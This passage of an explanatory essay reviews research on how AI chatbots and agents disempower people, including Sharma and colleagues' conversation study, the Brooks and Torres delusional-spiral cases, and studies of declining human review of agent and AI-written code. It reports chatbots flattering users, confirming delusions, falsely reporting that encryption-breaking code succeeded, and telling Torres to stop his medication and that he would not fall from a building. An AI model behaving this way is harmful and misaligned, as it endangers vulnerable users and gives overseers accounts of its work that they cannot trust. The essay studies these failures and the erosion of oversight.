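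A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient learns about their own health. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor does exactly what the patient would want. The researchers counted *actual* distortion only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

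They also rated four *amplifying factors*, which they expected to make distortion more likely without being harmful in themselves:

- authority projection, when the user treats the AI's judgement as superior to their own
- attachment, when the user treats it as a close friend or romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, when the user needs it to get through the day
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a bereavement or isolation

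### How a model rated the conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors, and described the behaviour it found. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

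To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations from a separate collection, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. In another test, the screening step removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full procedure would have flagged for moderate or severe distortion potential.

Under the instructions for rating beliefs, a conversation normally gets a lower rating if the user keeps challenging the AI's claims. But asking "are you sure?" and then accepting more and more confident claims doesn't count as resistance.

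### How often it happened

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of actual distortion of belief | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of action | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, society and culture | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
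| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of values. They don't take this as evidence that it never happens, because people can drift from their values for years without noticing, as some do in relationships.

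Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, which kept the overall rates low. Its own rate was low partly because the rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless to the user's control over their actions. That low rate therefore means that few people discussing software handed the AI decisions about their lives or values, but it doesn't measure how well they controlled their code.

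Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that this would still be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations a day. Neither figure gives the number of people affected, which depends on how the severe conversations are spread among users. If they were spread at random, someone who has ten conversations a week for fifty weeks would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one in the year. If they all happened to the same few people, in every conversation those people had, only 0.076 per cent of users would be affected. The true share must lie between these extremes, and a sample of separate conversations can't narrow the range.

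Counting conversations also gives a single recipe request the same weight as an exchange that lasts days. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not detect a belief that grew over several weeks of separate chats or tell whether someone later acted on advice.

Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect rater. If the whole procedure wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, about 300 of the roughly 1,140 conversations flagged for severe distortion of belief would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations is far too small to detect such an error rate. Missed cases lower the estimate, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They say their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

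### What happened in the flagged conversations

When a conversation could distort beliefs, the AI most often endorsed what the user already thought and seldom made things up. It also gave confident answers to questions it had no way of answering, most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. One group of users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking, and the AI answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

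A person who asks "am I crazy?" wants to know whether their theory is true, and an AI that would agree either way doesn't help them find out. This pattern resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, though nobody measured how confident these users were before and after their conversations.

Conversations about values followed a more consistent pattern. Users asked who was in the right, and the AI called their partners, relatives or colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to end the relationship. Users almost never objected. When users let the AI decide how they should act, they mostly asked for complete scripts, especially for personal relationships. In one group of conversations, the AI wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, chose the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending each message.

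Some people sent such messages and regretted it. A summary of about 50 cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such statements are good signs that an action did not fit the person's values, but the outcome probably influenced who made them. Many of the messages had led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. Someone whose AI-written message had won a partner back would have had less reason to complain that it didn't sound like them, even if it was just as far from what they would have written.

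People whose beliefs had become distorted, by contrast, mostly still believed the conspiracy theory the AI had endorsed, and had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions because of it. Regret can reveal a distorted action, but it is less likely to reveal a distorted belief, because a person who recognises that a belief is false has usually already given it up.

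Roughly as the researchers had expected, the stronger an amplifying factor was, the more often a conversation had potential for distortion, and the more often that potential led to actual distortion. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual distortion. This doesn't establish that attachment causes distortion, since a person who already holds an unusual belief may become attached to the AI because nobody else agrees with them.

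### Approval and the rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

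The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

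Better models could have raised the rate of potential distortion without causing more distortion. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about answers that didn't work and 35 conversations with potential for distortion, or 3.5 per cent. If a better model prevents 200 of the complaints, only 800 rated conversations remain, and the same 35 make up 4.4 per cent of them.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which their beliefs had actually become distorted. They did so much less often when they had taken actions they regretted and could see the harm. The ratings don't show what users would have thought of a more careful reply to the same question, but they are consistent with the experiments in which people rated flattering advice more highly.

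Sharma and colleagues then asked whether a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training, would correct this. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let a standard preference model choose the best answer. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Training with that preference model would therefore do little to reduce disempowering replies on these prompts, even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

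Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which supplied the conversations and the models that rated them. A piece from Santa Clara University quotes a general warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies are more inclined to publish research that reflects well on them. Deliberate selection is less likely here because the rise during 2025 and the preference model's failure to help do not reflect well on Anthropic. The researchers also published their rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own logs. Until one does, the rates apply only to Claude and its users.

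### Allan Brooks and the formula

One long transcript can show how a belief develops step by step, which a rate per conversation leaves out. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, reconstructs the case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto. In May 2025 he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. He wrote about 90,000 words, or about 8 per cent of the text, and ChatGPT produced more than a million.

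| Step | Who introduced it |
|---|---|
| A question about the number pi, then doubts about how scientists model the world | Brooks |
| The judgement that these doubts were "incredibly insightful" | ChatGPT |
| A vague idea about time and numbers | Brooks |
| A name for the resulting theory, and valuable uses for it | ChatGPT |
| A demand for proof | Brooks |
| The claim to have broken the encryption that protects payments | ChatGPT |
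| A mission to warn security experts and government agencies | ChatGPT |
| The worry that he had drawn unwelcome attention | Brooks |
| The statement that an agency was probably watching him | ChatGPT |

Brooks contributed ideas, questions and doubts, and ChatGPT repeatedly claimed that more was at stake. The table depends on what the reporters selected. They read hundreds of pages of the transcript, which has more than 3,000, and used AI to search and summarise it, so a complete count might show that Brooks played a larger part.

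He first voiced doubt at midnight on the first day, eight hours after asking about pi, by asking ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times. In a review of such cases, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote one of his questions, which began "You're not just hyping me up, right".

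Brooks, who had not finished high school, also lacked the knowledge to check the work himself. ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. Its long, orderly answers looked rigorous to him. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, saw warning signs in how ChatGPT mixed precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

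ChatGPT drafted messages to experts, and Brooks sent them. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious the findings were, when it was actually evidence against the theory. As the silence continued, Brooks began to lose his certainty, according to Michigan Public (2026). ChatGPT told him "The work is sound" when he asked whether it could all be a hallucination.

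He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0 per cent. Brooks confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it conceded that none of it was real. He told Michigan Public that the experience had left him with suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy.

### Eugene Torres and the simulation

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) reports a case that ended less clearly. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT's reply included a question about whether he had ever felt that reality had glitched. He answered that he hadn't really, but that he did sense a wrongness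 about the world.

Torres had raised a topic and expressed a vague unease. ChatGPT then told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and that the world had been built to contain him. He asked how to escape and listed the drugs he was taking. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with people. He followed this advice. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT answered that he would not fall.

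About five days in, Torres told ChatGPT that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT made this part of the story too, attributing the message to "the Pattern's hand".

His doubts grew when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and ChatGPT's suggestions for raising it, such as pawning his smartwatch, didn't work. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote. ChatGPT replied that he had been meant to break. It described a plot against him and 12 other people, announced its own moral reform, and gave him a new mission to expose the deception to OpenAI and the press.

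Torres believed this too. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who studies such conversations, told the newspaper that the chatbot was still being sycophantic. Torres had stopped wanting to hear that he was a Breaker and now suspected manipulation, so the chatbot was agreeing with him by confessing to it. When the article appeared, he was still talking to ChatGPT and thought he was protecting a sentient AI.

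### Why voicing doubt was not enough

Both men's doubts grew when things they expected outside the chat didn't happen. Experts didn't write back to Brooks, and the money didn't reach Torres. Brooks eventually raised his doubts with another source, while Torres raised his in the same conversation, where the answer drew on the same history as the earlier ones. This plausibly explains why their cases turned out differently, though two cases can't prove it.

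ChatGPT's reassurances to Brooks all depended on the same chat history, so, like the flattering replies in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, they were not independent evidence. Fifty reassurances may have been only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A test by the New York Times supports this explanation. The reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's conversation, each of fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt began. Yet Gemini had rejected the discovery when Brooks presented it in full in a first message. The earlier messages therefore seem to have mattered more than which company's model replied. The comparison is loose because Brooks asked Gemini to judge the claim, while the reporters asked the models to continue the conversation.

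Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines" that keep adding to the scene in progress. A base model continues a document in a similar way, and this would explain much of the story without ChatGPT having any aim. Moore suggested that models may have learned the urgency and the cliffhangers from thrillers and film scripts, or that OpenAI might have encouraged them by training for engagement, in which case the direction would come from a commercial aim. OpenAI's Andrea Vallone said the company wants people to return regularly but not to use ChatGPT for hours on end.

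Other people don't always raise the missing doubts, and some users have nobody to ask. When Brooks sent a friend of 20 years a screenshot of the theory, the friend replied that Brooks might be onto something, and several friends came to share the belief. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter of users had no support from other people or had rejected it.

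### Logs of other delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had appeared in the news. The researchers listed 28 behaviours of users and chatbots and had a model mark where each occurred. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, close to the researchers' agreement with one another, which was 0.61.

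More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues leave open whether these topics prolong conversations or come up because the conversations are already long.

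These percentages describe conversations that had already gone badly wrong. The team left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without coming to harm, so the study cannot establish whether 80 per cent is unusual. An equally flattering chatbot might do most people no more harm than giving them a high opinion of their own ideas.

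In an interview with Stanford HAI, Moore attributed the problem to a badly adjusted social habit more than to "the evil AI." The models tend to extend conversations and defer to the user, which makes them pleasant assistants, but they have no way to slow a conversation that is getting out of hand.

Newer models still have this problem. *DelusionEval* extends the newspaper's replay test to 677 conversation histories taken from users' transcripts, and compares newer models' behaviour with the original chatbot's replies. Because the histories contain an older chatbot's messages, the test can show whether a newer model would help a person who is already deluded. Testing whether it would have led them into the delusion requires a conversation that starts from the beginning.

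A 2026 lawsuit describes the same failure to respond to doubt. Michael Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and finally led him to attempt suicide (Ars Technica, 2026). In the logs, ChatGPT reportedly persisted after he wrote that he feared he was delusional. These are one side's claims, and the article gives no court finding on what caused his illness.

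### What case reports can establish about cause

The people in these reports might have become ill without a chatbot. Gruber (2025) argues that the opening of the New York Times article gives plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Columbia University researchers likewise say in Columbia Magazine that they have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people affected were already close to serious mental illness.

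Even a full transcript may not settle what was wrong with the person. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist, who met him after the episode, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks denies that cannabis played a part.

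Timing gives only weak evidence. Reports seemed to increase after OpenAI released an especially flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, but some episodes began before its release and others came after OpenAI had started to withdraw it.

Case reports are even weaker evidence of how common these harms are. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes its collection of chatbot harms as "necessarily anecdotal", because nobody had monitored them systematically. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review avoids journalists' preference for dramatic stories, but it includes only people who saw a psychiatrist and mentioned the chatbot.

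Some cases would occur by coincidence. According to Columbia Magazine, more than a million people a year develop schizophrenia or a related disorder. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, roughly one in twelve people worldwide. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, more than 80,000 of them would fall ill each year at the average rate, and many would probably tell it about their delusions. A 1 per cent increase would add over 800 people a year, too few to detect by collecting stories.

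Harm could also be concentrated in a small group of users. Micah Carroll, who studied chatbots trained to maximise engagement, told the New York Times that they behaved normally with the vast majority of simulated users and harmfully only with the susceptible ones. An average over all users would then look reassuring even if the people most at risk were being harmed.

Transcripts give better evidence about particular actions than about what caused an illness. Torres might have had a crisis after his breakup anyway. But he stopped taking his medicines after ChatGPT told him to, and he says he was following its instructions.

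## Coding and research with AI agents

Torres carried out ChatGPT's instructions himself. With an *agent*, the person sets a task and the AI system takes the steps, such as searching the web, running programs or editing files. The person may approve every step, redirect the agent now and then, or wait for the result. All three are closer to delegation than to the augmentation Kees and janus had in mind, but how close depends on how much the person supervises.

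### Four measures of a looser loop

Suppose the high-street writer asks an agent to find out what happened to the shops in other towns that closed a street, and to write a two-page summary. The agent takes 60 actions. The writer could supervise it in any of three ways, with invented numbers:

| | Approves every action | Watches and interrupts twice | Reads only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per human input | 1 | 20 | 60 |
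| Share of actions reviewed | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Time per reviewed action | 3 seconds | 60 seconds | none |
| Total time spent reviewing actions | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | none |

The writer who interrupts the agent twice gives far fewer inputs than the one who approves everything, but spends twice as long examining the agent's work. Someone who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that the writer who approves everything spends more time examining it.

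The fourth measure is who sets the goal. The writer set it in all three cases, but only in general terms. The agent may have decided which towns to compare, and whether harm to shops meant lower sales in the first year or closures after five years. Either decision could reverse the summary's conclusion.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked some of these measures in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

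Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A *turn* is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions does not necessarily mean that people are watching more closely. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise as people switch to automatic approval, even if they object less often overall. Settling this would require counting refusals as well. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

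Many interruptions also have little to do with steering. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32 per cent of the time, to change the requirements 5 per cent of the time, and because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much 17 per cent of the time. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or redirect Claude in the middle of only about 3 per cent of turns.

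Users can still redirect the agent between turns, however, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most users could step in fairly often. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, people now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so a good part of many users' work depends on how they supervise it.

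Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This resembles picking a branch on Loom, except that the agent decides when to offer a choice and which options to include.

Anthropic also examined the service other companies use to build on its models, and found less human involvement on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the tool uses and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise least closely when the agent makes the most decisions.

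### What happened to review when output doubled

Programmers usually have a second chance to catch mistakes, because colleagues normally review a proposed change to shared code, called a *pull request*, before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

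By April 2026 the average active developer at the company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Part of the rise came from changes that affected everyone there. Allowing for these, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
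|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. These figures and the table imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of the total, and that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

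Among changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved code without scrutiny because an AI wrote it. The share of changes reviewed by a human seems to have fallen mainly because there were more changes to review.

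The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It also doesn't show whether a person chose the design. That choice matters for steering because several designs may all work, and whoever chooses between them decides which future changes will be easy.

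The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably caused it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But it was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had agents, so part of the difference reflects how they already worked.

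*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI. A newcomer who relies on an agent may therefore be both the least able to spot its mistakes and the least likely to have a colleague look for them.

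*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He et al. found no such difference at their company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its work independently. Someone can steer an agent well and still need a second opinion, because an error in their own instructions will look correct to them.

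### Whether people understand what they approve

Reviewers increasingly read code with AI's help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 per cent had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Most (89 per cent) also checked whether AI comments on the code were valid. These developers are actively reviewing the code, but the AI's description of it partly determines where they look.

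Research on how well developers understand AI-written code is mixed. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues as evidence that such code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership, a loss that the software researcher Storey calls "cognitive debt". He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no extra difficulty extending code that others had written with AI. These findings are compatible, since code can be easy for a newcomer to extend even if the person who first accepted it never understood it. Sharma and colleagues found low rates of disempowerment in software conversations, but this doesn't settle how well developers understand the code.

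A direct test would be to ask people about a change soon after they approved it, without letting them consult the AI. They might be asked what the program will do with an unusual input, or why it uses this design instead of the obvious alternative. A person who can't answer may have approved good code, but could hardly have steered its design.

### Two readings of fewer approvals

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

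Two explanations fit the falling number of interventions. One is that the agent needed less correction, so the staff lost nothing and could give more attention to what it should do and to the cases where it went wrong. Anthropic defends this view in general, arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The other explanation is that people got used to good results and stopped checking them.

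What separates them is how many of the agent's mistakes people catch:

share of mistakes caught = share of mistakes looked at × chance of noticing a mistake when looking at it

Someone who approves each of the agent's 60 actions after three seconds looks at every mistake but might notice only 10 per cent of them. That is a plausible rate for a glance, given how readily Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers. Someone who studies six actions for a minute each may notice 80 per cent of the mistakes in those six. If they choose the six at random, they catch only 8 per cent of all mistakes, but if they have a good sense of where agents go wrong and their six include half of the mistakes, they catch 40 per cent.

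So supervision by exception can be four times as good as approving everything, or slightly worse, depending on whether people know where to look. Researchers could test this by planting known mistakes in an agent's work and randomly assigning people either to approve each step or to watch and interrupt. As in the earlier test of deference, they could also make the agent less reliable partway through and see whether people start checking more often.

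Even without making mistakes, an agent can work towards a slightly different goal from the one the writer intended. To detect this, someone writing about the high street would have to write down beforehand what would count as harm to the shops, then compare that with the measure the agent used. The writer could also change the definition halfway through and see whether the summary changed with it.

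As Anthropic acknowledges, software suits supervision by exception because people can run a program and see whether it works. A summary of traffic research can't be tested this way, and checking it may take the same expertise as writing it.

### The argument from pace

Even skilful supervision takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, and that people stay involved because of their "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving. These are Anthropic's own accounts of its work.

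Anthropic describes its bottleneck as a textbook case of *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computing. Let h be the share of a job that only a person can do, measured by the time it took before AI, and let AI do the rest s times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, and 20 of those hours require a human. If AI does the other 80 hours of work in 8, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so AI can make it at most five times as fast.

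Now suppose the team hands half of the human part to the AI as well, leaving 10 per cent human-bound.

| Speed of AI on its part | Speed-up with 20% human-bound | Speed-up with 10% human-bound | Gain from the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 100% |

Cutting human work saves little time when the AI is slow, so a team might well keep that work for the sake of quality, but the same cut nearly doubles the team's speed when the AI is fast. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, even if they are as useful as before. Running several agents at once doesn't raise the limit on how many projects one person can finish, because each project still needs 20 hours of human work.

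He and colleagues saw this pressure at a company where reviewers couldn't keep up. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which let it keep pace without getting people to review faster.

A large rise in code doesn't mean an equal rise in research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

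The formula also leaves out some choices, such as hiring more reviewers or producing less. *the final bottleneck*, a developer's essay from February 2026, describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust and sometimes takes a break from pull requests altogether. The essay's alternative to throttling is to let machines review what machines write. Throttling will be harder for a company whose rivals don't do it than for a volunteer project.

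### The cyborgists' reply

In 2023, a commenter on *Cyborgism* cited Amdahl's law against the whole proposal, arguing that agents would outcompete people working with simulators. The commenter would have been very surprised if the method had sped up research by even 50 per cent, which is the gain the law gives when AI does a third of a team's work instantly.

A reply conceded that human-steered AI would eventually lose to fully autonomous AI, but added that "it isn't set in stone how far human-steered AI can go", so people should build the tools and knowledge to stay in the loop for as long as possible. The main hope expressed in the post was for kinds of thinking that neither people nor models could do alone. Amdahl's law compares two speeds at the same job, so it doesn't apply to work that nobody could do before. It is an open question whether such work exists in alignment research, and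 the post admitted that it might not.

*Cyborg Periods*, a post from the same month based mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, gives the reply a longer view. It divides the history of each field into up to three periods:

- In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI.
- In the *cyborg period*, people and AI together outperform either alone.
- In the *AI period*, AI outperforms people, who contribute almost nothing or make the result worse.

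In early 2023 the post placed alignment research in the human period, programming in the cyborg period and chess in the AI period. A cyborg period might be brief, or a field might skip it. But the post argues that even a short one could be pivotal, because people with AI have more power to influence the future than people had before, and afterwards they may have too little power to change course. People could also use the extra power to make AI more dangerous or to widen inequalities between people.

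A comment under the post suggests telling the periods apart by asking how someone with $1,000 for a project would best divide it between human and AI labour. In a cyborg period, they would spend some on each, even if either price changed tenfold. In an AI period, moving a dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company was still paying for both human and AI labour, as in a cyborg period, but its AI spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold.

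Commenters disagreed about whether an AI period is possible. One argued that a person with a chess engine can't do worse than the engine, because they can always play its move. But a person who always does that contributes nothing, and one who sometimes overrules the engine has to know when. If an AI makes the better choice in 999 of 1,000 decisions, and a person overrules it ten times, including the one time it was wrong, they make one decision better and nine worse. Overruling it then helps overall only if the one improvement matters more than the nine mistakes combined. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which suggests that this problem is common.

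The comment with the budget test considers an AI that does everything better than people and reliably serves their wishes. People would still have to supply the wishes, so the commenter wasn't sure whether to call that a cyborg period or an AI period. This may be the most important case for the sole-steering claim, since a person could be useless as a researcher and still decide what the research is for.

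### Sensible handovers that add up

Suppose a council invites comments on closing the high street. Residents are busy, so they have agents write their letters. The council receives thousands, so an official has an agent sort and summarise them. Everyone saves time and can change the instructions whenever they like. But if the agents fill in most of the arguments, the council no longer learns much about what residents think, even though nobody decided to abolish the consultation.

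Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to whole economies, cultures and states. They use *disempowerment* to mean humanity's loss of collective influence, whereas Sharma and colleagues applied it to one person's beliefs, values and actions.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, large institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them, and a state that lived off taxes on AI companies might be similar. As AI replaces human work, institutions depend less on people, who then have less power to defend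 the influence they have as voters and consumers.

This can happen even if no AI system has aims of its own. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose to those that don't, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to hand more over to AI. One sector also can't easily rescue another. For example, if the state redistributes wealth from AI to people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on the state even though it no longer needs them.

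*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment or a serious accident could provoke strikes, laws or a collapse in investment while people still had the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may not notice in time, or may fail to coordinate, because the same economic pressures also affect politics and culture. Their argument makes this plausible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

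The observations of programmers support only the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A company under pressure to produce more handed part of its review to AI, but its managers still chose the target and could have restored human review by accepting slower work. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They suggest measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised.

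### Augmentation as a safety strategy

Someone could meet every test of steering within a session and still have little effect on where a field goes. Suppose half of all research teams keep people closely involved and work at five times the old speed, the limit in the Amdahl example. The other half hand nearly everything to AI agents and work at twenty times the old speed. People would then closely steer only a fifth of the research. If funders moved money to the faster teams, that share would shrink further.

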